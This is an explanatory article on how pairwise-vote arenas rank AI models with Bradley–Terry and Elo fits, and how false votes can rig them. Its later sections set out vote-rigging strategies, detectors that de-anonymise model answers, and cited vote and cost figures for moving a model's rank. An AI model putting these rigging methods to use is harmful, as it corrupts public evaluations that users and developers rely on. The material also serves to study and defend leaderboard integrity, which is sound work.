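# Rigging Bradley–Terry and Elo rankings through strategic pairwise votes

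## How are pairwise votes turned into a ranking?

Several public leaderboards, called arenas, rank AI models by popular vote. In each comparison, or battle, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into one score per AI model. Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is closely related to the Elo rating in chess. Since anyone can vote, a person with a stake in the outcome can cast false votes, which are meant to move a ranking rather than report which answer is better. How far a minority of false votes can shift a leaderboard depends on how scores are calculated from votes.

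The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group with roots at UC Berkeley, opened in April 2023. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. The first leaderboard ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes (LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes the site's statistical methods, reports around 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Arena (2026) now reports more than 82 million votes. Artificial Analysis and DesignArena run leaderboards on the same principle (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, *Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026).

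### One battle, from prompt to record

The user may type any prompt. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. As Chiang and colleagues described Chatbot Arena, the user could then vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they could pick a winner. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat.

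When choosing which models to compare, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), typically gives publicly available models an equal chance of selection, with a higher rate for some new and leading models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

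LMArena filters out some votes before calculating the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives figures for two filters that were strengthened in July 2025: one removes about 10% of votes because their prompts repeat too often, and the other removes under 4% because the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. For each remaining battle, a basic ranking uses only a record of the first model, the second model and the result. This record omits the prompt and the two answers, and nothing in it shows whether the vote was honest.

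### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor i a single number θᵢ, its strength, and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal θ each win half the time. A lead of 1 in θ means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The odds that i beats j are exp(θᵢ − θⱼ), so the odds that A beats C are the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. If both of those are 3 to 2, then A must beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time, whether or not any votes compare A and C directly.

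Assigning each model a single strength is a strong assumption. Users might well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can represent that cycle. But the assumption also lets an arena rank hundreds of models in one order when many pairs have been compared only a few times.

The strengths can't be observed directly, so the operator estimates them by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of θ that make the recorded votes most probable. This means maximising the sum, over all battles, of log P(winner beats loser). With only two models, the estimate can be calculated directly. If A wins 60 battles out of 100, its estimated lead is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. With more models, a computer has to search for the maximum by fitting an ordinary logistic regression.

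When the likelihood is at its maximum, each model's actual number of wins equals the number predicted by the fitted strengths, summed over all its battles. If a model wins more often than its score predicts, its score must rise. This changes the predictions for its opponents, whose scores must then adjust too, and so on through their opponents. A new vote therefore means a new estimate for the whole table, and Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a vote on two models can change the rank of a third.

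Real votes follow the formula only roughly, so a model's score depends partly on how often it faced each opponent. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each battle by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so that the scores approximate what a uniform draw of pairs would give. LMArena introduced an improved version of this weighting in July 2025. The weighting also makes a vote on a rarely drawn pair count more than a vote on a common one.

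The current fit also adjusts for factors other than model strength, such as answer style on some leaderboards. In May 2026, Arena added two corrections for battles that begin inside an ordinary one-model chat. It had found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies.

The formula has only two outcomes, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS's December 2023 update, *Chatbot Arena*, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule in whole numbers, in which each win counts as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses against a rival therefore has the same record as one with 60 wins and 40 losses, and the same lead of 0.405. Discarding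 the ties instead leaves 50 wins and 30 losses, which raises the lead to 0.511. The half-and-half rule brings the scores of closely matched models closer together. It also treats two excellent answers the same as two useless ones, because a "both are bad" vote counts as a tie.

### Points on the leaderboard

Leaderboards do not print θ. They use the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

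P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

The two formulas agree if R equals θ multiplied by 400/ln 10, plus any constant. One unit of θ is thus worth about 173.7 points. (Huang and colleagues write the conversion as 400 times the score. That is correct for the output of the early leaderboard code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, because the code builds ln 10 into the regression and its scores come out already divided by that number.)

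A rating gap of d points gives the higher-rated competitor an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with each tie counted as half a win. A gap of 2 points gives 1/1.9886, or 50.3%, and a gap of 100 points gives 1/1.5623, or 64.0%.

| Gap in points | Gap in θ | Expected win rate of the higher model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.012 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.288 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.576 | 64.0% |
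| 200 | 1.151 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 2.303 | 90.9% |

Near the top of a leaderboard, the gaps between models' scores are often small. A user who saw only a handful of battles could not notice a 2-point difference between two models, but the leaderboard still ranks one above the other.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score changes no prediction. The operator therefore has to anchor the scale by fixing one model's score. The early code set llama-13b at 800 points, and Chatbot Arena later set mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1,114. A score of 1,200 doesn't show how good a model is by itself, and scores from separate fits are comparable only if the fits share an anchor.

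### Online Elo, and why Chatbot Arena dropped it

Chatbot Arena did not start with this batch fit. Its first leaderboard used online Elo, the method familiar from chess, which updates ratings after each battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The 400-point formula gives the expected result, and K scales the rating change. The early code used K = 4. If a model rated 1,100 beats a model rated 1,000, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or 1.44 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the lower-rated model wins instead, it gains 2.56 points and the other model loses 2.56. In both cases, no other ratings change.

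Under online Elo, the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1,000 points and beat each other once, the batch fit rates them equally, but online Elo puts the second winner ahead. That model was the slight underdog by the second battle, so it gained a little more from its win than it had lost in its defeat. The final difference is about a twentieth of a point with K = 4 and nearly 3 points with K = 32. Such differences can add up over thousands of battles. The blogger bryanyzhu, in *Blog posts*, describes a Chatbot Arena demonstration in which running the same matches in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

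This sensitivity is useful in chess. Players improve and decline, so recent games should count more, and federations can update ratings without collecting every game ever played. LMSYS argued in December 2023 that neither reason applied to AI models, because it had the complete history of votes and most models do not change after release. It had already tried to stabilize the ratings by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results, which gave stable scores but confidence intervals that were too wide. It then switched to Bradley–Terry, which produced almost the same rankings. The main gain was a better estimate of the uncertainty.

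The assumption that models don't change can fail because, as LMSYS acknowledged, a company can alter a model behind its public interface without notice. LMSYS had been pooling votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older version over the newer one. LMSYS was unsure how much of the gap came from the models and how much from a change in the users or the opponents.

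People still call the leaderboard's ratings Elo scores, as Fleisig and colleagues note, but the current code fits a Bradley–Terry model and only reports the result on Elo's scale. The method affects how long a false vote influences the ranking. Under online Elo, later honest votes gradually reduce its effect. In the batch Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's date makes no difference, so a false vote counts until the operator deletes it.

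### What the interval around a score means

A leaderboard score is an estimate from a limited sample of users and prompts, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the operator collected the votes again many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would produce.

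LMSYS first computed these intervals by bootstrapping. It drew votes at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, refitted the scores, and did this many times to see how much the scores varied. In July 2025 LMArena switched to a direct formula that gives nearly identical intervals with much less computing. Chiang and colleagues had recommended a version of the formula that remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley–Terry assumption is false.

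The documentation of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind LMArena's leaderboards, includes an example fitted to a public set of votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 1,124 points and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the same model has 1,098 points (1,082 to 1,114), and Grok 4 has 1,093 (1,078 to 1,108). The leader's interval is entirely above the other two, but those two overlap heavily, so it is unclear from the data which of those models is better.

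Arena now shows this ambiguity as a "rank spread" next to the plain rank. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. Among the ten models in the example, Grok 4 could rank anywhere from second to eighth.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many votes. For two evenly matched models that meet only each other, with no ties, the gap between their ratings is still uncertain by about 7 points either way after 10,000 votes. Reducing that to 2 points would take roughly 116,000 votes.

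The confidence interval around a score reflects only sampling error. The calculation treats every vote as a sincere opinion, so a batch of false votes shifts the interval along with the score, and the extra votes tend to narrow it.

### The same formula in reward models

An arena vote is one kind of preference label, a record that a judge preferred one answer to another. The judge can be a person or an AI judge, a language model instructed to compare answers. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers to prompts, and then use the scores to train another model to give higher-scoring answers. As Huang and colleagues note, Bradley–Terry also applies here. θᵢ and θⱼ become the scores of two answers, and training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answers tend to score higher. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its users' votes and turns the difference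 between two answers' scores into a simulated vote, which gives a new model a provisional place on the leaderboard before enough people have voted. The leaderboard fit estimates one number for each AI model, whereas a reward model computes its scores from text, so a label on one pair of answers can also change the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

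## How far does one false vote move a score?

Suppose a leaderboard has only two models, and A has won 60 battles against B and lost 40. A's fitted lead is ln(60/40). Another vote for A makes it ln(61/40), so the lead grows by ln(61/60) = 0.0165, or 2.87 points on the leaderboard's scale. A real leaderboard has hundreds of models that share opponents, so a vote on one pair also shifts the other models' scores. Statisticians call the estimated change in a fitted score from adding, removing or reversing one vote that vote's influence. One formula gives a vote's influence on every model at once, whether the vote is honest or false.

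### The influence formula

At the fitted scores, each model's observed wins equal its expected wins. Suppose someone adds a vote for model i over model j, a result that has probability p under those scores. Model i gains one observed win but only p expected wins, so its observed wins now exceed its expected wins by 1 − p. Model j gains 1 − p expected wins and no observed win, so it falls short by the same amount. Observed and expected wins still match for all other models. The scores then have to shift across the table until they match for every model again.

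How far they move depends on how fast expected wins respond to scores. If the gap between two models widens by a small amount δ, the chance that the first beats the second rises by about p(1 − p)δ, which is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. With n votes on the pair, the first model's expected wins rise by n × p(1 − p) × δ. Call n × p(1 − p) the pair's stiffness: the larger it is, the less the gap has to change to absorb one surplus win. Balancing all the models at once gives

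HΔ = (1 − p)(eᵢ − eⱼ), and therefore Δ = (1 − p) H⁻¹(eᵢ − eⱼ)

- Δ is the list of changes in θ, one per model.
- eᵢ is a list with a 1 in model i's place and zeros elsewhere, so eᵢ − eⱼ holds +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for everyone else.
- H is a square table with a row and a column for each model. The diagonal entry for a model adds up the stiffness of all its pairs. The entry for two different models is minus the stiffness of their pair, or zero if they have never met.
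- H⁻¹ reverses H. It turns a surplus of wins into the change in scores that removes the surplus.

H has an ordinary inverse only once the scale is anchored, but the choice of anchor doesn't affect the gap between any two models.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, give this formula with a small correction. A new vote also adds to H, so they divide the result by 1 + h, where h is p(1 − p) × (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀH⁻¹(eᵢ − eⱼ). In the 60–40 example, the pair's stiffness is 100 × 0.24 = 24, and the plain formula gives 0.4/24 = 0.01667. The correction brings this down to 0.01650, and the exact answer is 0.01653. With thousands of votes per model, the correction is too small to matter. (The version printed by Huang and colleagues contains an extra factor of p(1 − p), which would make the answer here about a quarter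 of the true one.)

### Three equal models

Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and each won exactly half of its 1,000 battles against each of the others. Every p is 0.5, so every pair has a stiffness of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250.

Someone now votes for A over B, which leaves A with half a win more than expected and B with half a win fewer. If A's score rises by δ and B's falls by δ, the gap between them grows by 2δ. This adds 500δ to A's expected wins, and A's new lead of δ over C adds another 250δ, for a total of 750δ. B's expected wins fall by the same amount, and C's don't change, because its losses against A cancel its gains against B. To match A's extra half win, δ must be 0.5/750, or about 0.00067. The gap between A and B therefore widens by about 0.0013, which is 0.23 points on the Elo scale.

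A vote for C over B works the same way with C in A's place. C rises by 0.00067, B falls by 0.00067, and A doesn't move relative to the average of the three. But A's lead over B has still grown by 0.00067, or 0.12 points, because B has dropped. (If the operator anchors the scale on C, the table will show A falling by 0.12 and B by 0.23. The gap is the same.)

If A starts 2 points behind B, it needs about 9 votes of the first kind to catch up, or 18 of the second. Those 18 votes also lift C by about 2 points, so if C started level with A, it ends up ahead, which cancels the place A gains by passing B. An attacker who cares about rank would do better to favour a model well below A, which can rise without reaching it, or one that is already above A.

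Only nine votes out of 3,000 are needed because the honest votes barely settle the order of A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of the gap between them is (e_A − e_B)ᵀH⁻¹(e_A − e_B), which also determines the effect of a direct vote. Here the 95% interval is the gap plus or minus about 18 points. A vote between two models with equal scores moves their gap by half of this variance, so the gaps that honest votes measure least precisely are also the easiest to shift.

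### Surprising results and reversed votes

The factor 1 − p measures how surprising the result was. Suppose A has won 900 of 1,000 battles against its only opponent, B. One more win for A adds 0.19 points to its lead. One more win for B cuts the lead by 1.7 points, nine times as much, because B had only a 10% predicted chance of winning. A tie counts as half a win, so its factor is ½ − p instead of 1 − p. A tie would therefore lower A's score here, though it wouldn't change the scores of two equally rated models.

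Reversing a vote is the same as removing it and adding the opposite one. When "j beat i" becomes "i beat j", removing j's win contributes p and adding i's win contributes 1 − p, for a total of 1. An added vote between equal models contributes 0.5, so a reversal has twice the effect. At 50 wins each, one more win for A raises its lead by 0.020, while turning one of B's wins into a win for A raises it by 0.040. A reversal has more than twice the effect of an added vote if the new winner was already the favourite, and less than twice if it was the underdog.

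Outsiders can't edit other people's votes on a leaderboard. But a regular voter who would honestly have chosen B, and chooses A for some other reason, changes the record as much as reversing an honest vote would. So does a labeller who submits a false preference label instead of an honest one. On six of the seven datasets that Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for influential votes, changing first place took between half and two-thirds as many reversals as removals.

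The formula holds for small changes. As someone keeps voting for A, further wins become less surprising and H grows, so each vote moves the score less than the one before. In the 60–40 example, multiplying the first vote's influence by 40 predicts that 40 more wins will add 116 points to A's lead, but the actual gain is ln(100/60), or 89 points. The error is negligible when the votes only need to close a 2-point deficit on a busy leaderboard.

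### Votes on two unrelated models

In the three-model example, the vote for C over B involved the target model's rival but not the target. We need a fourth model, D, to see the effect of a vote that involves neither.

Suppose first that all four are equal and every pair has 1,000 votes. One more vote for C over D raises C's score and lowers D's, but the gap between A and B stays at zero. A and B still have identical records, so any fit must give them the same score.

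In an uneven schedule, suppose A has met C 1,000 times and D only 100 times, while B has met D 1,000 times and C only 100 times. A and B have met each other 1,000 times, as have C and D, and each pair has still split its results evenly. A vote for C over D now lifts A relative to B by 0.07 points. The vote makes C look stronger and D look weaker, so A's results against C count for more and B's results against D count for less.

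| Added vote | Change in A's lead over B: three models, even schedule | Four models, even schedule | Four models, uneven schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| C over B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| C over D | – | 0 | 0.07 |

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) treats the models as points in an electrical network and each compared pair as a wire between two points. If each wire's conductance, the ease with which it carries current, equals the pair's stiffness, then a vote feeds a current of 1 − p into the winner and draws it out at the loser, and the resulting voltages are the changes in score. The effective resistance between two points is the voltage difference between them per unit of current, and *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) gives the same expression for it in H⁻¹ as the one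 above.

Each vote acts like a wire in an electrical network, and adding wires anywhere can only lower the resistance between two points. More honest votes therefore weaken the effect of a direct vote for A over B, even if the honest votes are between other pairs. With 1,000 votes per pair and equally strong models, one vote for A over B raises A's score relative to B's by 0.35 points when there are two models, 0.23 when there are three and 0.17 when there are four.

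In this circuit, current runs from C to D partly through A and partly through B. A vote on C and D leaves the gap between A and B unchanged exactly when A and B are at the same voltage. This happens when the stiffness of A's pair with C, divided by that of its pair with D, equals the same ratio for B. Engineers call this a balanced Wheatstone bridge. The ratios can match even if the pairs have different numbers of votes, but they rarely will on a real leaderboard, where models arrive at different times.

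Min and colleagues correctly state that any vote *can* affect the target's rank. They also offer an informal proof of a stronger claim, that a vote on two models changes the score of any third model with enough votes. They argue that the third model's score depends on the scores of the other two. It does, but their argument doesn't rule out effects that cancel, as they do in the even four-model case.

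Bradley–Terry violates "independence of irrelevant matches", the condition that a result between two other competitors never changes the order of A and B. In the uneven example, 29 votes for C over D would be enough for A to make up 2 points on B. The condition is trivial with fewer than four competitors. According to *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016), ranking by the sum of each competitor's results satisfies it, but no rule can combine it with a certain kind of monotonicity.

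### Why battles without the target matter

A direct vote between A and B moves the gap between them at least as much as any other vote with an equally surprising result. This is because, in the electrical picture, if current enters at A and leaves at B, no other point can have a higher voltage than A or a lower one than B. This fits Huang and colleagues' search for decisive votes in Chatbot Arena data, where every vote whose removal helped two models swap places involved at least one of the two.

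But a voter can't choose the pair. Imagine 100 equal models, each with 20,000 battles spread evenly over the others. A direct vote for A over B shifts the gap between them by 0.034 points, so A needs 59 such votes to make up a 2-point deficit. Only one of the 4,950 possible pairs is A against B, however. Another 98 pairs match A with some other model, and 98 more match B with some other model. A vote for A or against B in one of these pairs shifts the gap half as much.

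Someone who votes only when A appears can therefore use 2% of battles, and closing the 2-point gap takes about 5,800 battles on average. If they also vote against B whenever B appears, they can use 4% of battles, and the gap closes in about 2,900. On an even schedule, votes in the other 96% don't affect the gap between A and B, but many of those battles involve models that A would have to pass next. This is the argument for omnipresent voting, in which an attacker casts false votes in every battle.

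The formula also explains a simple rule proposed by Fleisig and colleagues, which is to vote for A if it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. A win for the worse model is more surprising, so it moves the scores further. It also lowers the score of the stronger model, which is likely to be a rival if A is near the top. The rule is less suited to a target in the middle of the table, because when both models in a battle rank above A, a vote for the worse one may lift it further above A.

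### The same votes under online Elo

Under online Elo with K = 4, a vote for A over an equally rated B adds 2 points to A and takes 2 from B. The gap widens by 4 points instead of 0.23, whether the two have met ten times or ten thousand times. A vote for C over B widens A's lead over B by 2 points, so votes without the target matter under online Elo too, as long as they involve a rival. A vote for C over D does not immediately change A's or B's rating, no matter how uneven the schedule. It can affect them only later, after C or D has entered other battles with its altered rating.

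Elo gains from false votes also fade quickly. Each battle against a similarly rated opponent removes about 0.6% of the error in a rating on average, so half the error is left after 120 battles. In a Bradley–Terry fit, false votes lose influence only as new votes dilute them. In the three-model example, nine false votes close a 2-point gap when each pair has 1,000 honest votes, but only about a 1-point gap when each pair has 2,000.

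### The link to the Borda count

On the even schedules, a vote for A over B raised A's lead over B exactly twice as much as a vote for C over B, and a vote for C over D did not change it. Counting wins and losses gives the same pattern. The first vote adds a win for A and a loss for B, the second adds only the loss for B, and the third adds nothing to A's or B's record.

The Borda count, an old election rule, works this way. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate scores a point for every rival placed below it. The candidate with the most points across all voters wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the judgements of people who disagree with each other. They defined an option's Borda count as its average chance of beating another option, and proved that the Bradley–Terry scores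 put the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

Their proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. If A has a higher score than B, it has a higher predicted chance of beating every common opponent, and a better than even chance of beating B. If all pairs have met equally often, A's expected wins therefore exceed B's. The fitted scores make expected wins equal observed wins, so A has also won more battles. The result is older than its use in AI. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes as familiar the fact that the model ranks by won-lost record when the schedule is balanced.

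An uneven schedule can break the match with raw wins. Here A has played mostly against a weak model, D, and B mostly against a strong one, C:

| Pair | Battles | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and D | 900 | A wins 600 |
| B and C | 900 | B wins 300 |
| A and B | 100 | B wins 60 |
| A and C | 100 | A wins 25 |
| B and D | 100 | B wins 75 |

A has won 665 of its 1,100 battles, and B has won 435 of the same number. But the Bradley–Terry fit puts B ahead by 70 points, because B did better against each shared opponent and also won their direct battles. If every pair had met 300 times with the same win rates, B would have had 505 wins to A's 395, and both rankings would have put B first.

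In this example, averaging the win rates over rivals, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, would also have put B first. Averaging fails when preferences run in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Every model averages 50%, so the Borda count is a three-way tie, as is a Bradley–Terry fit if every pair meets equally often. But if A and B have met 1,000 times and the other pairs only 100 times each, the fit places A about 60 points above B. Chatbot Arena counteracts this by giving more weight to rarely drawn pairs, which brings its ranking closer to the Borda order than the raw numbers of battles would suggest.

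The link matters because voters can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, which is a well-known weakness. A voter whose favourite is A, and who thinks A's main competitor B is better than C, can still rank C above B to take a point from B without changing A's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded that people who label data for AI training have the same incentive. Fleisig and colleagues applied the argument to arenas, where the equivalent is a vote for C over B in a battle without A. But arenas hide the models' names until after the vote, so the attacker first has to work out which models wrote the answers.

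## What does it take to promote a model by voting only when it appears?

The simplest way to promote a model is target-only voting, which means repeatedly requesting battles, voting for the target model whenever it appears, and abstaining otherwise. The voter has to recognise the target's answer, which is difficult because the models' names are hidden. This anonymity is an arena's first protection against false votes. Someone who can't tell which model wrote which answer can only guess, and a guess hurts the target as often as it helps.

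### Recognising a model by its wording

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models "Who are you?" and searched the replies for the name of the model or its maker. For 13 models, more than 90% of the replies contained one of these names. For one version of GPT-4o only 16% did, and for Gemini 1.5 Flash none did. Most models name only their family, such as Llama, and not the exact version. Chatbot Arena also already discarded votes on answers that mention a model's name.

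A model's choice of words is harder to hide. Huang, Nasr and colleagues built a separate detector for each combination of target model and prompt. They collected 50 answers to the prompt from the target and 50 from other models, counted how often each word appeared in each answer, then fitted a logistic regression to most of the answers and tested it on the rest. On English prompts, the detectors for seven well-known models were right 92% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the length of the answer, accuracy was 63% to 78%. Detectors were more accurate on prompts about maths or code and on prompts in other languages. With the best type of prompt, accuracy was above 95% for most of the 22 models in the study.

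Other experiments confirm that the signal is strong. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained neural network could tell almost any two models from different families apart with over 90% accuracy. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) summarises a harder test, in which the network had to identify which of five chat systems wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, while a simple word-frequency method was right 85.5% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the experimenters shuffled the words of each text, and 73.1% with only formatting marks such as headings and lists. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, and in the main test within a single family, accuracy on a pair never exceeded 85.5%.

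### Prompts the detector has not seen

The detectors of Huang, Nasr and colleagues work only on prompts prepared in advance. A detector that worked on any prompt would be a greater threat, because LMArena removes votes on prompts that repeat too often. An attacker with 200 prepared prompts who needed 200,000 battles would have to use each prompt about 1,000 times.

*InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 200 prompts held out from training. In each test, the detector was given one answer from the target model and one from another model, and had to pick the target's. The table shows the results on prompts from a public set of arena votes.

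| Target model | Word counts | InterPol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.1% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 100% |

Word counts did much worse here than in the earlier study. For GPT-5, the newest target that Cho and Kim tried, simple word features reached 80% to 82%, against 96% for InterPol. Unfamiliar prompts are probably the main reason for the drop. In the earlier study, each detector had been trained on about 40 of the target's answers to the same prompt. A less likely explanation is that newer models are harder to recognise, because the lowest score was for GPT-4o, the oldest of these targets, and the same version of it was among the 22 models in the earlier study.

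InterPol replaces word counts with a small language model that scores how much an answer resembles the target's. Cho and Kim trained it on pairs of answers with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for reward models, but the "winner" is the answer the target wrote rather than the one a judge preferred. To make the training harder, they added answers from a second small model that they had partially trained to imitate the target. Without the prompt, the detector's accuracy fell by three points for GPT-4o and one point for Gemini, and rose for Claude, so most of the signature is in the answer itself.

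However, InterPol distinguished GPT-4o from the smaller GPT-4o mini only 74% of the time. In a second test, against seven highly ranked models with similar scores, it averaged 95% for GPT-4o and 99% for Claude, but only 81% for Gemini, where an ordinary neural classifier did better. Its accuracy in distinguishing Gemini from GLM-4.6 was 58%, not far above guessing. It was also less accurate against models missing from its training (85%) than against those it had trained on (93%).

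A company promoting its own model has an extra advantage, because it can calculate how likely its model would have been to write a given answer. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used this principle to build detectors for three open models. The detectors recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and rejected 87% to 90% of the others. Fleisig and colleagues compared these probabilities across a set of open models and identified the right one more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a paid interface, they compared the answer letter by letter with a single fresh answer from each candidate. This cruder method was right 40% to 50% of the time, which is above chance.

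### Images are easier

An attacker can usually tell which model made an image, even in the many image arenas that supply the prompts themselves and so prevent attackers from preparing for them. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*. They took 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis's image leaderboard and generated several images for each prompt with each of 19 models. They used an image encoder to turn every picture into a list of numbers that reflects its content and style, then attributed each test image to the model whose own images were closest on average. This identified the exact model about 87% of the time, against 5% for guessing. The method works because one model's images for the same prompt tend to look alike, while different models make different choices about whatever the prompt leaves open.

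*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 22 models, raised this to 91%. A detector that only had to decide whether an image came from one chosen target was right 99.2% of the time, but always answering "no" would be right 95% of the time if the target made one image in 22. The method also relies on access to the rival models. An attacker who could query only the target would have caught just 37% of its images at a false alarm rate of 1% on other images.

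Because every prompt is new, the attacker has to generate new comparison images for each battle. Naseh, Peng and colleagues estimate that generating five images from every commercial model, which gave roughly 85% accuracy, costs about $5.40. At that rate, 10,000 battles would cost $54,000. By contrast, an attacker on a text arena can train a detector once and reuse it.

### A small simulation: careless and dishonest votes

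Recognizing a model is useful only if a manageable number of votes can then move the ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models. Their best-known result, that 10% of bad votes can move a model by up to five places, concerns careless voters rather than dishonest ones. When random choices replaced 10% of the votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

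Deliberate votes for the target had a larger effect. At the same 10%, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. (The paper prints the last of these as a gain of nine places, but it is 11.)

The 10% probably refers to a tenth of the target model's own battles, which would be a few hundred votes at most and would explain the modest gains. A tenth of all the votes would be 5,500, more than the total number of battles involving any of the three models, and that many extra wins would have carried any of them to the top or close to it. Small shifts in these results may also be noise. Llama-2-7b-chat dropped two places with 1% of false votes in its favour, even though extra wins can't lower a model's score in a Bradley–Terry fit.

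### A large simulation: votes and interactions

Huang, Nasr and colleagues used a much larger record of 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users. Their simulated attacker requests a battle, and the arena draws two models roughly at random. If the target is one of them, the attacker recognises it 95% of the time and votes for it. Otherwise the attacker abstains. The simulation recalculates the Bradley–Terry scores after every 1,000 battles until the target reaches the intended rank.

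The study counts votes and interactions separately. An interaction is any battle that the attacker requests, whether or not a vote follows.

| Target model | Honest votes on it | Move | False votes | Interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| llama-13b | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
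| llama-13b | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Moving the fifth-ranked model, Claude, to first place took 3,127 votes, less than 0.2% of all the votes in the record. Claude needed 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues attribute to the large number of votes the third-ranked model already had. A wide gap between the two models' scores would have the same effect.

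The last-ranked model, llama-13b, rose four places with 381 votes. It rose 50 places with fewer than half the 3,127 votes that Claude needed to climb four. This fits the influence formula, because llama-13b had few honest votes and lost most of its battles. But llama-13b needed more votes than Claude to rise four places as a share of its honest total, at 16% compared with 7%.

According to the study's abstract, an attack takes roughly a thousand votes. Among the top five models, the counts range from 163 to 3,756, depending on which model moves and how far. The paper states that moving a model one place always takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its results include two exceptions. Raising gpt-4o-mini from fourth to third took 1,236 votes, and lowering GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125.

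### Why the attacker needs so many battles

Claude's rise took 66 interactions for every vote. The reason is that the target rarely appears. If an arena draws two of n models at random, any one model appears in 2/n of the battles. An attacker who recognises it a share a of the time therefore needs

interactions per vote = n / (2a)

With 129 models and 95% recognition, each vote takes about 68 interactions on average. The formula predicts 212,000 interactions for Claude's 3,127 votes and 26,000 for llama-13b's 381, close to the simulated 206,000 and 24,000.

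Once an attacker can recognize the target model reasonably well, better recognition therefore saves little. To lift llama-13b by 50 places, an attacker with a perfect detector needed 80,000 interactions and 1,246 votes, while one with a 90% accurate detector needed 100,000 interactions and 1,383 votes.

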